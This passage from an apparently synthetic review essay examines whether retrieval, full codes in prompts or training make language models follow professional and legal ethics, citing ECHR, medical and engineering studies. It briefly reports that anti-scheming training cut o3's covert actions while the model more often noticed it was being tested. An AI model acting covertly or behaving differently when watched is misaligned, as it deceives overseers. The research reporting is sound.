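|---|---|---|
| Could injure tenants | Wait and check the repair | Tell the authorities |
| Causes discomfort only | Keep the confidence | Keep the confidence |

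Since neighbouring cells differ in only one respect, a reader can see which fact changed the verdict. The owner's refusal matters only if someone could get hurt. A model that retrieved all four cases would have good evidence about which similarity to look for, even without a written principle. An ordinary archive might take decades to produce such a clear comparison, or might never produce one.

The number of cases grows quickly as dimensions are added, though. Two dimensions with two settings each give four cases, but ten give 1,024, and people have to judge enough of them for the collection to be useful. The experts' list of dimensions also largely determines which features of a case can count, a role that critics of analogy assign to a principle. If the engineers do not think to include whether the tenants could discover the defect themselves, no case will show whether it matters.

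## Does retrieved doctrine bring models closer to expert verdicts?

A retrieval system can draw on past decisions and on the doctrine that courts have built from them. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) used judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to test whether doctrine brings a language model's verdicts closer to a court's. Their discussion paper, *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, comes from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods.

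Judges in Shenzhen already use language models to draft decisions, and a busy judge may be tempted to trust the draft. Human judges must justify their decisions in terms of doctrine, and Engel and colleagues wanted to know whether the same requirement would constrain a language model.

### The cases and the doctrine

The experiment uses 13 cases about Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of assembly. Engel and colleagues print a sample case in which police near the Turkish town of Silopi turned water cannons on demonstrators who had not notified the authorities of their gathering. One demonstrator fractured her hip.

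In such cases the Court asks a fixed series of questions. Does Article 11 cover the gathering? Did the state interfere with it? If so, did the law provide for the interference, did it serve a legitimate aim such as public safety, and was it "necessary in a democratic society"? If the answer to any of the last three questions is no, the state has violated the article.

Each model received the short summary that the Court's staff circulate before a decision. The model had to answer "Violation" or "Non Violation" and write reasons in the style of the Court. Engel and colleagues varied what else the model received across six treatments.

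| Treatment | Added to the case summary |
|---|---|
| Zero context | Nothing |
| Doctrinal context | A written outline of Article 11 doctrine, with 16 questions |
| Vector retrieval | Passages from the Court's own guide to Article 11, found by similarity |
| Graph retrieval | Precedents, questions and examples found by following links in a map of the doctrine |
| Additive | The results of both searches, in separate sections |
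| Fusion | An outline of the case that GPT-5 prepares from both searches |

### Searching by similarity and by structure

Vector retrieval resembles the search in the apartment example, with some improvements. Software cuts the guide into blocks of three numbered paragraphs and ranks them twice, once by embedding and once by the keywords they share with the case. Keywords matter in law because a term such as "foreseeability" has a technical meaning. The program then combines the two rankings with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

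$$\text{RRF}(d)=\frac{1}{60+r_{1}(d)}+\frac{1}{60+r_{2}(d)}$$

Here $r_1(d)$ and $r_2(d)$ are the positions of passage $d$ in the two lists. A passage ranked tenth in both lists scores 2/70, or about 0.029. One ranked first in one list and fortieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026, so the formula favours passages that rank fairly high in both lists. Another model then compares the 30 highest-scoring passages with the case more closely, and the judging model receives up to 20 of them.

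Graph retrieval uses a knowledge graph, a set of items (nodes) joined by labelled links. Four nodes represent the stages of the Court's analysis and 18 represent the tests within them. A language model extracted precedents, legal questions and example situations from the guide in advance and attached them to these nodes. For each new case, a model picks three to seven of the 22 nodes as starting points, and the program follows the links outwards for up to five steps. It treats precedents within two steps as primary authority and more distant ones as support. A model then discards irrelevant material and adds information of its own about the remaining precedents.

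For the Silopi demonstration, a model would probably start from the node for "necessary in a democratic society". Links from that node lead to material on dispersing crowds and using force, even if no passage mentions a border road. A similar graph of the engineers' code could link the exception in clause II.1.c to clause II.1.a, so a search that found one would also fetch the other. SIROCCO followed similar links between hand-encoded cases.

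In the fusion treatment, GPT-5 first lists the questions the case raises, then adds relevant passages and citations under each, and finally marks the questions likely to decide the outcome. Its instructions forbid it to suggest answers. The model under test then writes the judgment.

### How often did the models agree with the Court?

The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the Court's. Engel and colleagues count seven models, but two of these are GPT-5 with low and high reasoning effort.

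| Model | Zero | Doctrinal | Vector | Graph | Additive | Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | 77 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 77 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5, low | 77 | 62 | 62 | 85 | 85 | 100 |
| GPT-5, high | 85 | 92 | 54 | 85 | 77 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69 | 85 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38 | 39 | 46 | 69 | 69 | 85 |
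| Average | 73 | 75 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 96 |

With no help, the newer models ranged from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with the Court in all 13 cases, to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which agreed in five. GPT-5 with high effort agreed in 11. Gemini's score is below the 6.5 expected from random guessing, but guessing would produce a score of five or lower 29% of the time.

With only 13 cases, each counts for 7.7 percentage points. Fusion's average gain of 22.7 points amounts to about three more cases per model, and vector retrieval's 7.3 points to about one. The standard errors, which measure how much these gains could vary by chance, are 6.3 points for fusion, 5.4 for graph retrieval's gain of 14.3, and 3.0 for vector retrieval. The outline's gain of 2.0 points is smaller than its standard error of 3.3. These standard errors group the rows of data by case. This more cautious approach is appropriate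 because the 4,914 rows that Engel and colleagues analysed cover only 546 combinations of case, model and treatment.

Engel and colleagues do not report in how many of the 13 cases the Court found a violation. If it found one in 12, a program that always answered "Violation" would score 92%, and retrieval could raise accuracy just by making models more likely to give that answer. Listing the 13 outcomes beside each model's answers would show whether this happened. Accuracy on forum verdicts has the same weakness.

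### Precedents or structure?

Engel and colleagues conclude that more elaborate representations of doctrine guide models more strongly. The averages rise at every step from the bare case to fusion, which fits this conclusion. But the written outline, the only treatment that supplied structure without precedents, made almost no difference.

One likely reason is that the "bare" case already contained some doctrine. The summary of the Silopi case ends with the Court's questions to the parties, including whether there was an interference and whether it was prescribed by law and necessary, so the outline would have added little. Snoswell and colleagues call this kind of preparation "moral packaging", and they found it in almost all of the 69 studies of models' moral competence they surveyed. A lawyer meeting the demonstrators for the first time would have to identify these questions alone.

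Graph retrieval did better on average than vector retrieval. The comparison is between precedents arranged by legal test and precedents chosen by similarity, so it doesn't test the effect of structure alone. The result also depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were trained before the Court decided any of the 13 cases, and the average for those two models differs from the overall average.

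| Treatment | The two older models | The five newer entries |
|---|---|---|
| Zero context | 71% | 74% |
| Doctrinal context | 77% | 74% |
| Vector retrieval | 100% | 72% |
| Graph retrieval | 90% | 86% |
| Additive | 100% | 86% |
| Fusion | 92% | 97% |

For the older models, passages found by similarity were enough, and the graph did slightly worse. The newer models gained nothing on average from similar passages but gained from the graph. GPT-5 with high effort got four more cases wrong with similar passages than with no help. Engel and colleagues do not explain this drop, but loosely relevant passages may have led the model away from a sound first reading, as poorly matched rules seem to have done with GPT-4o-mini on forum stories. Neither precedents nor structure clearly helped more, though arranging precedents by legal test looks safer for newer models.

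### Could the models have known the answers?

The Court publishes its judgments, so the newer models may have seen these 13 during training. Engel and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that a model that had memorized the answers would not improve when given doctrine. This rules out perfect memorization, but a model might recall a judgment only when retrieved text cues it.

The two older models avoid that problem, but they could have found the answers in the Court's guide. The Court decided the test cases after October 2023, and Engel and colleagues cite the guide's 2025 edition, which may discuss some of them. They do not report checking for such passages or removing them. These passages could help explain why both older models scored 100% with vector retrieval, but they can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 searched the same guide and did badly.

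GPT-5 prepared the outlines used in fusion for every model, and its training data run to September 2024. GPT-4o's perfect score with fusion may therefore be partly due to a stronger model that could have been trained on some of the judgments. Engel and colleagues also added fusion, which gave the best result, and the written outline after registering their plan for the other four treatments.

### Better reasons, or more citations?

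A model can reach the Court's verdict for poor reasons, so Engel and colleagues also gave each judgment an "answer score" between 0 and 1. Other language models grade the judgment on eight criteria, such as legal accuracy, depth of analysis and use of precedent, and these grades make up 85% of the score. The rest comes from automatic measures, including similarity to the Court's own text.

A second figure, the composite score, also counts the quality of the retrieved material. For the four treatments with retrieval, it is three-quarters answer score and one-quarter retrieval quality. For the two without retrieval, it equals the answer score, according to the paper, but in the published results it is only three-quarters of the answer score for every model. GPT-4o with no context, for example, has an answer score of 0.558 and a composite of 0.418. The calculation seems to have counted the missing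 retrieval quality as zero.

| Treatment | Answer score | Composite, as published | Composite, by the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero context | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Doctrinal context | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Vector retrieval | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Graph retrieval | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Additive | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Fusion | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the stated rule, vector retrieval slightly lowers the composite score instead of raising it by 0.146, and fusion raises it by about 0.07 instead of 0.225. The answer score allows a fairer comparison because it measures the same thing in all six treatments, and fusion still scores 0.14 higher on it.

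Part of that gain comes from citations. Use of precedent and openness about sources make up 25 of the graders' 85 points, and these two criteria improved most. A model with the Court's guide in its prompt can cite exact paragraphs, which a judge can then check, but this doesn't show that the model weighed the competing interests any better. Most of the graders were also among the models being tested, and they may give higher scores to reasoning that resembles their own.

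The quality of a model's reasons was only weakly related to whether its verdict was correct. With vector retrieval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the Court every time but had an answer score of 0.64, while GPT-5 with high effort agreed in barely half the cases and scored 0.70. Across the whole experiment, a correct verdict had a higher composite score than an incorrect one about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship.

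Engel and colleagues suggest that retrieval compensates for weak reasoning, so it helps poor judgments most and can harm good ones. The pattern could also come from differences between models, since GPT-5 writes judgments that receive high grades and happened to do badly with vector retrieval. Their analysis of this pattern pools all the models, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

### What agreement with a court leaves open

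A verdict under Article 11 is a legal finding, not a moral one. The Court also leaves national authorities some discretion, called the margin of appreciation, so it can find no violation even when its judges would have preferred the police to act differently. A model that predicts the finding perfectly has learned how much the Court will tolerate. A government lawyer needs to know that, but it may be less helpful to someone deciding whether to order a crowd to disperse.

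Engel and colleagues ran the experiment because they worry that lawyers will write submissions designed to sway a model. They also did not test this danger, since all their case summaries came from the Court's neutral staff. They could test it by giving each model two versions of a case, one slanted towards each side, and measuring whether doctrine makes the verdict change less often between them.

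### Clinical ethics and AI regulation

Medicine seems well suited to the same approach, since hospitals have written codes, committees and records of hard cases. In *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, Dutta Roy (2025) proposes a system that would use all of these. It would first gather the medical facts, the patient's wishes and the family's story. It would then search for a similar past case, weigh the principles of bioethics, and describe what might follow from each option. Other ethics programs could also contribute advice.

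Dutta Roy works through two real cases on paper. In the first, the family of a 68-year-old man with multiple organ failure wanted every possible treatment, including resuscitation. The hospital asked the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for people in England and Wales who lack mental capacity, for permission to withhold some treatments if he got worse. The court refused. Dutta Roy comments that patients have no right to interventions beyond appropriate medical care, which seems to favour the hospital. But the paper reports no recommendation from the system to compare with the court's decision.

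The second case concerns 22-month-old conjoined twins. One had severe heart disease, depended on her sister's circulation, and would probably not have survived separation. Dutta Roy accepts that BAIA may not find a good precedent for a case this rare. SIROCCO had the same difficulty with the first case of a new kind.

The search step also has a flaw that better data won't fix. BAIA would treat any sufficiently similar past case as a paradigm, whether or not people agreed about it, so it could present a bitterly divided committee's decision as settled. Dutta Roy describes the proposal as theoretical and plans to test it on actual cases, so the reduction in clinicians' distress and the more consistent decisions are still predictions.

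In *Grounded Ethical AI* (November 2024), Siqueira de Cerqueira, Khan and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland presented a working system for software developers. Three copies of a language model, two acting as programmers and one as an ethics specialist, discuss a project and write code for it. They can retrieve text from the EU's AI Act, a set of European ethics guidelines and an international standard for managing AI.

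In the main demonstration, the agents designed a tool to screen job applications without bias. The search found relevant sections of the Act, but some of the code lacked precise citations, and the reviewers noted features that the Act treats as high-risk. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues report that a second version reduced both problems, though citation accuracy still needed work. Vague citations are a serious fault here because the developer must be able to find the provision and check that the code complies with it. They give no error rates and no comparison with the same agents without retrieval.

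### The missing clinical comparison

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled study comparing a retrieval-supported model with a clinical ethics committee. The search did not cover nursing, psychology or legal ethics separately, so such a study may exist in those fields. It did find clinical studies on related questions.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, turned 168 articles of Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics into 986 questions. They tested eight models on these, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, and concluded that current models are unreliable and unsafe for giving such advice on their own. The questions would work well for testing retrieval, because each comes from a known article that researchers could supply or withhold.

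Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, asked five models for a yes or no on 60 invented dilemmas, with no retrieved text. Pairs of models gave the same answer 79% of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, however, and a statistic called kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which was about 0.54 because the models answered "no" more often than "yes". The result is 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most of the clear differences involved Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, which approved the proposed action in 17% of its answers, compared with 39% to 44% for the other models.

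The study includes no expert verdicts, so it can't show which model was right. But it does suggest that if two hospitals use different models, retrieving the same ethical code for both models might make their advice more alike. Researchers could measure this without first agreeing on the correct answers.

Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, study cases about patient autonomy, which they say often takes precedence when the principles of medical ethics conflict. Principlism doesn't rank its four principles, so a system that retrieved only those would miss a priority that many clinicians apply. Retrieving committee opinions as well might supply that priority.

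A proper comparison would give one model the same cases with no text, with a code, and with a code plus past opinions. A further condition would use irrelevant text of the same length, to check that any gain comes from the content. The committee would decide without seeing the model's answers, and its opinions on the test cases would have to stay out of the corpus.

### Is there a correct verdict to match?

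All these designs assume that models should match expert verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues reject this assumption for most difficult moral questions. Of the 69 studies in their survey, 52 scored models against a reference answer, although reasonable, well-informed people can disagree about such questions.

Pooling people's opinions doesn't solve the problem, because different ways of pooling them can give different answers. Suppose three engineers on a panel agree that the apartment building's inspector should tell the authorities only if the danger is serious and the code's exception to confidentiality applies.

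| Panel member | Serious danger? | Exception applies? | Tell the authorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the panel accepts each condition for reporting the danger, yet a majority also votes against reporting it. A model trained to match the panel's verdict would learn not to report it, while a model that followed the panel's majority view on each condition would.

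Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model is reasonable. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes. Its stated reasons should also be the real basis of its verdicts, but none of the studies they surveyed had checked this.

Some institutions have the authority to settle a question for the people under them, even while reasonable people still disagree about it. A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, for example, binds the state concerned whether or not its government accepts the reasoning. Similarly, an engineer may want to know what the profession's ethics board would expect, and that question can have a definite answer even if the underlying moral one does not. Matching a board's rulings is therefore a sensible test of whether a model can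 tell professionals what their board expects of them.

The reply is weaker for bodies that only give advice, as many hospital ethics committees do. It also doesn't justify treating every ruling as equally certain. Judges on the same court can disagree, and a model that sides with a large minority has made a different kind of mistake from one that reaches a verdict no judge would accept. Engel and colleagues partly addressed this by having a language model check whether each verdict that differed from the Court's was still defensible on the limited facts supplied, but they do not report how many were.

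## Does a strong model still need to be shown the code?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the European Court of Human Rights in all 13 cases without retrieved text, and rules of thumb helped GPT-4o-mini less than they helped weaker models. If models keep improving, retrieval may become unnecessary, depending on what models lack when they make mistakes.

Suppose the engineer asks a model to tidy up the inspection report and drop the remarks about the dangerous defect. The model might comply because it hasn't learned what the engineers' code requires (a failure of knowledge). It might have learned the code but put pleasing the user first (a failure of disposition). Or it might have learned the code and be disposed to follow it, but treat the request as ordinary editing (a failure of recognition).

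Retrieval supplies knowledge directly. It can also help the model recognize that a clause applies, because the model can compare the clause with the request. That works only if the system runs a search and finds the right clause. The search may miss it, since a request to tidy up a report shares little wording with a duty to protect the public. Retrieval can't supply the disposition to follow the clause, so a model can read clause II.1.a and still write the shortened report.

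### Ordinary requests that break a code

*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models help professionals break their own codes. A language model wrote 3,433 requests that each conflict with a particular clause in one of fifteen Russian-language codes, for professions from notaries to nurses. Each request has a twin with the same setting and people, in which the professional asks for something legitimate. Without the twins, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

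Fourteen combinations of model and reasoning mode answered the same 279 conflicting requests and their twins, and another language model compared each answer with the clause. The table shows eight of these combinations. The other six avoided a conflict in 13.6% to 26.2% of their answers.

| Model | Answers without a conflict | Share of all answers that were safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9% | 66.3% |
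| Qwen3.6-27B | 71.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.9% | 41.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.5% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 28.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 17.6% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.8% | 1.8% |

The best model wrote something that conflicted with the clause for 42 of the 279 requests. The models differ mainly in how often they refuse. The share of answers that fulfilled the request without breaking the clause stayed between 9.7% and 22.6% for all fourteen models, so Anichkov and colleagues accept that their ranking measures caution more than broad conformity to a code. The models were still selective, since none refused more than eight of the 279 matching harmless requests.

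A model's line and generation mattered more than its size. Qwen3.6-27B scored more than four times as high as Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation. Within the Qwen3-VL line, a model with 235 billion parameters scored only 5.8 points higher than one with 8 billion, a difference that chance could explain. The judge was built on Qwen3.6-27B, which could have biased it towards Qwen models, but a check with tasks from another model family put any advantage for the Qwen family at 6.8 points at most, compared with gaps of 43 to 56 points between the two generations. Newer models don't always score higher, though, as DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4-Flash scored almost the same.

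In every condition, the tested models received only the request, without the clause. Anichkov and colleagues also filtered the requests so that they contained little wording from the clause or the scenario. The results therefore provide a baseline for an experiment on retrieval, but no estimate of how much retrieval would help.

### Did the models know, and did they notice?

In 551 answers the model added a warning without refusing, and 400 of those still contained the conflicting text. The model had already flagged some problem in these 400, so supplying the clause might not have changed the outcome.

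Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, lowered the scores of two of the three models tested this way. On the requests answered in both modes, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 63.8% to 42.0% and Qwen3.6-27B from 71.4% to 52.9%. Together they stopped refusing 44 requests. They broke the clause with a warning in 21 of these, did the job acceptably in 19, and broke the clause silently in only four. Reasoning seems to have made them more likely to finish the task without making them worse at recognizing the conflict with the clause.

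Most violations (2,215 of 2,622) came with no warning, which is consistent with any of the three failures. Failures of recognition probably explain many of these cases. The eleven lower-scoring models respected prohibitions 28.7% of the time but obligations only 14.3%. A professional who breaks an obligation often does so by asking for a text that leaves something out, such as a client statement that combines items the code requires to be listed separately. The engineer's request for a shortened report is another example.

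Qwen3.6-27B was both the judge and one of the models tested. It broke the clause in 28% of its own answers, but identified those violations when it judged the answers with the clause in its prompt. Its verdicts also depended on the clause. When Anichkov and colleagues took 300 answers judged to be violations and swapped in a clause from another profession's code, 91% of the verdicts changed to no violation. These results suggest that retrieval could help, but the judge's prompt also described how each request threatened the clause, and the judge only had to look for a violation, whereas an assistant has to write an answer.

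Models do far better when someone asks them an ethical question outright. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) has 107 short scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality, based on 24 professional and official documents. In a typical one, the model is a doctor whose patient asks whether an operation will affect a job the patient loves, and the honest answer is discouraging. Twelve models had to choose an action without seeing the documents, and 95.9% of the time they chose the one the documents support.

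DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 was tested in both studies and scored 97.8% on the direct questions and 28.7% on the drafting requests. The 69-point gap doesn't measure any one thing, because the studies used different codes, languages and judges, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi told their models to think step by step. But a model that did so well on the direct questions probably didn't fail on the drafting requests mainly because it knew nothing about professional duties.

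Choosing the right action is also weak evidence that a model knows the code, since a person with no medical training could make many of the same choices. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also classified the reasons the models gave. The models invoked the correct professional framework in only 46.1% of answers and a general value such as honesty in another 42.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite invoked the right framework most often (76.9%) and Gemma 2 27B least often (25.6%). However, the three language models that classified the reasons often disagreed, and one of them found the correct framework in 28.9% of answers overall. No practising professional checked the scenarios.

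In a second experiment, naming the profession raised accuracy from 88.1% to 89.1%. The scenarios that left it out still described the relationships and facts, so the models could usually work out the setting, and telling a model that it is a doctor added very little. The study did not test showing the models a clause from an ethical code, which contains much more information than a job title.

### Whose ethics comes first?

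Professional duties sometimes conflict with ordinary morality, as when a lawyer keeps secrets that a friend might feel bound to reveal. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (Asscher and Musolesi, 2026) claims that models already rank the two, whether or not anyone intended it. They learn a ranking from the codes, forums and samples of professional work in their training data, and developers then adjust it, often without stating their assumptions about good practice.

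The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how any model ranks professional values against general ones. It also leaves open which should rank higher, since the ethicists it draws on disagree. Andrew Chesterman, writing about translation, holds that a professional ethic must give way to more general ones, while Benjamin Freedman, writing about medicine, says that professional morality places professional values higher.

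Asscher and Musolesi propose finding a model's ranking by giving it a series of nearly identical cases. For example, a client tells a legal adviser in confidence about a danger to other people, and the danger grows from vague to imminent from case to case. The case in which the model first breaks the confidence marks the threshold where preventing harm outweighs the professional duty.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's second experiment similarly uses pairs of scenarios with the same professional duty but different levels of danger. Accuracy was 93.7% when the danger was high and 83.4% when it was low, and some individual results were extreme.

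| Medical duty | Model | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest with the patient | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.8% | 100% |
| Keep the patient's confidence | Gemma 3 27B | 92.5% | 30.0% |

The first duty requires the doctor to disclose information and the second forbids it, but the model disclosed more under both when the stakes were high. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found the same tendency in several other models. This suggests that the models apply a general sense that serious matters should be disclosed, even where the professional threshold for disclosure is different.

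In the apartment case, this tendency would lead to the Board of Ethical Review's verdict, but it would lead to the wrong verdict when a patient's secret is alarming yet falls short of the exception in the medical codes. Even a model that knows the duty in outline could benefit from seeing the code here, because the code specifies the threshold for disclosure. American lawyers, for instance, may break a confidence to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The model would still have to apply that threshold instead of its own.

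### More context, a larger model or a few definitions?

*More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compares three ways to improve a system on a related task, which helps in judging whether retrieval is the best use of a fixed budget. The models read sentences from news articles and political manifestos and identified which of 19 values, such as tradition or personal security, each sentence expressed. They did not have to judge anyone's conduct.

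The retrieved material came from 58 short entries that define the values and explain how to tell similar ones apart. For each input, the system added the two closest entries. Two of the models, both versions of DeBERTa, are small classifiers that Yeste and Rosso trained for the task. The other three are general language models from 2024 and 2025, which received instructions but no training for the task. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Macro-F1 balances missed values against false alarms and counts rare values as much as common ones.

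| Model (parameters) | Sentence only | Sentence, retrieval | Whole document | Whole document, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base (184 million) | 26.0 | 27.3 | 28.5 | 31.4 |
| DeBERTa large (435 million) | 24.2 | 25.8 | 28.0 | 29.4 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 19.8 | 21.9 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 21.5 | 24.1 | 17.1 | 19.4 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 20.8 | 23.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 |

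Reading the whole document raised the trained classifiers' scores by 2.5 and 3.8 points, although the gain for DeBERTa large came mostly from one of its three training runs. It lowered the scores of all three general models, by as much as 4.4 points for Qwen2.5. Larger size brought no consistent gain in either group. Retrieval raised every score, by 1.3 to 3.0 points.

These gains are small and start from a low base, and retrieval also caused many errors. For DeBERTa base, retrieval changed the set of values assigned to 46.5% of the sentences. Of those changes, 23% produced a fully correct answer and 20% made a fully correct answer wrong. In one article, an entry on the security of society helped the model classify a minister's remark about immigration, but also led it to wrongly add that value to another sentence about irregular arrivals.

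To find out why retrieval helped, Yeste and Rosso replaced the two closest entries with two random ones. Gemma gained almost nothing from the random entries, and scored 1.3 to 2.4 points higher with relevant entries than with random ones. DeBERTa base, which they retrained with the random entries, improved from 28.5 to 31.1, and relevant entries added only another 0.3. DeBERTa apparently learned the entries' content by seeing them repeatedly in training, while Gemma, which was not trained, needed the relevant entries for each input.

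Retrieval therefore looks most useful for a model that nobody has trained on the code in question, however large that model is.

### Putting the whole code in the prompt

The engineers' code is only a few pages long, so an operator could skip the search and give the model all of it every time. In the toy search at the start, clause II.1.a ranked third and never reached the model. Providing the whole code would have included that clause and the exception it triggers, and would have come closer to following the Board's rule that nobody should read a section "in a vacuum".

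For the Board's archive, by contrast, the costs are roughly as follows if an opinion averages 1,500 words and a provider charges $3 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

| Text in the prompt | Tokens | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Five retrieved passages | 2,000 | $0.006 |
| A 3,000-word code | 4,000 | $0.012 |
| 600 opinions | 1,200,000 | $3.60 |

The difference between the first two rows hardly matters. The archive costs 600 times as much as the passages, and many current models could not accept it in one prompt. Providers often charge less for text repeated in every prompt, which narrows the price gap but does not raise the length limit. For an organisation with a short code and a long record of cases, it makes sense to include the full code and search only the cases.

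A model won't necessarily use a clause that is in its prompt. Gemma's prompts already contained one-line definitions of all 19 values, but the model still did better when two relevant entries followed them. An operator could get a similar benefit by supplying the full code and then repeating the clauses that a search ranks highest.

The layout of a policy can matter too. Anichkov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Weng, Feng and Xie that moved a policy's exceptions, without rewording them, from the individual clauses to a section at the top. This changed up to 9.1% of a model judge's verdicts, beyond the usual variation between runs. Anichkov and colleagues also cite a study in which model judges kept applying their own standard of safety when the policy in the prompt departed from it. Long safety codes have also made some models' answers worse.

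### Training the code in

Developers can also teach a model the code in advance, so the prompt doesn't have to include it. In an influential method described in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model the company's safety policies along with a request, and it reasoned about the relevant parts before answering. A second model, which could also read the policies, picked out the best examples. Guan and colleagues then removed the policies from the prompts and trained the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so it had to learn to recall the policies unaided. Finally, they rewarded answers that were scored highly by a judge with access to the policies.

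This method addresses all three failures, because the examples show a model recalling a rule, noticing that it applies and obeying it. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used it to teach models a short set of rules against covert action. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may account for part of the drop.

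But training covers only the rules that developers choose to teach. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach gpt-oss-20b the company's own policies, and the model avoided a conflict with the Russian codes in only 35.5% of its answers, though it ran at its lowest reasoning setting and had little room to deliberate. Across all fourteen entries, the models did best on clauses about confidentiality, where 61.1% of answers avoided a conflict, compared with 27.9% for other clauses. Anichkov and colleagues suggest this is because general safety training already covers privacy. Few developers train a model to disclose conflicts of interest the way a notary must.

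Training a model to follow a particular profession's ethics also risks changing how it behaves elsewhere. Asscher and Musolesi propose a reward that balances the two aims:

$$R_{\text{total}}=\alpha R_{\text{prof}}-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$R_{\text{prof}}$ scores how well the model follows the desired professional ethic. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's new behaviour, $\pi$, has moved from its old behaviour, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The developer chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A large $\beta$ preserves more of the model's other behaviour, but also more of its old ranking of duties.

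Training a model on a code costs a lot up front but little per question. Most professional bodies lack the staff and access to do it, and they would have to repeat it whenever the code changed. With retrieval or a code in the prompt, they would only need to edit a text file. OpenAI offered this option in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content according to a policy the operator supplies with each request.

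Citations are also easier to check when the text is in the prompt, because a simple program can confirm that a quoted clause matches the source word for word. Without the text, a model has to quote from memory and might give a clause's old number, such as II.1.e for the duty now in II.1.f. The user would have to look up the code to notice the error.

The methods also fail in different ways. A search can miss the relevant clause, a model can overlook it in a long prompt, and a trained model can misremember it. An operator can detect a failed search by reading the list of retrieved passages, but has no such record to check when a trained model misremembers. However, only training does much to stop a model from helping with a violation it has noticed.

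Researchers could give Anichkov and colleagues' 279 pairs of requests to one model with no code, with the relevant clause, with the whole code, and with whatever clauses an ordinary search returned. They could also test a copy of the model trained on the code. The difference between the results with the relevant clause and with no code would show how much a perfect search could achieve. Responses to the harmless request in each pair would show whether seeing the code made the model refuse legitimate work.

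## How far does the choice of texts decide the verdict?

Suppose the owner of the apartment building sets up an assistant for the engineers he hires. Its corpus contains the inspection contract, a guide to client confidentiality and clause II.1.c of the NSPE code. The engineer asks whether to report the defect, and the assistant advises against it, quoting all three documents accurately. In effect, the owner decided the question when he chose the documents. His influence depends on how closely the model follows the texts it receives.

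### Opposite policies for the same dilemma

*Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (Rao, Khandelwal et al., 2023) tested how far the choice of texts decides the verdict, using four dilemmas and five OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4. In one dilemma, Monica has done most of the work on a research paper. Her friend Aisha, who fell ill during the project, asks to be first author because her PhD applications may depend on it.

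For each dilemma, the researchers wrote nine policies that ranked one value above another, and nine more that reversed the ranking. The policies ranged from abstract to specific. In Monica's dilemma, an abstract policy was "loyalty over objective impartiality", while a specific one mentioned Aisha and the norms of scientific publishing. Each model had to apply the policy strictly and answer that the person should act, that the person should not act, or that it could not decide.

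| Model | Answers that fitted the policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.24% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 68.05% |
| text-davinci-002 | 78.01% |
| text-davinci-003 | 83.10% |
| GPT-4 | 93.29% |

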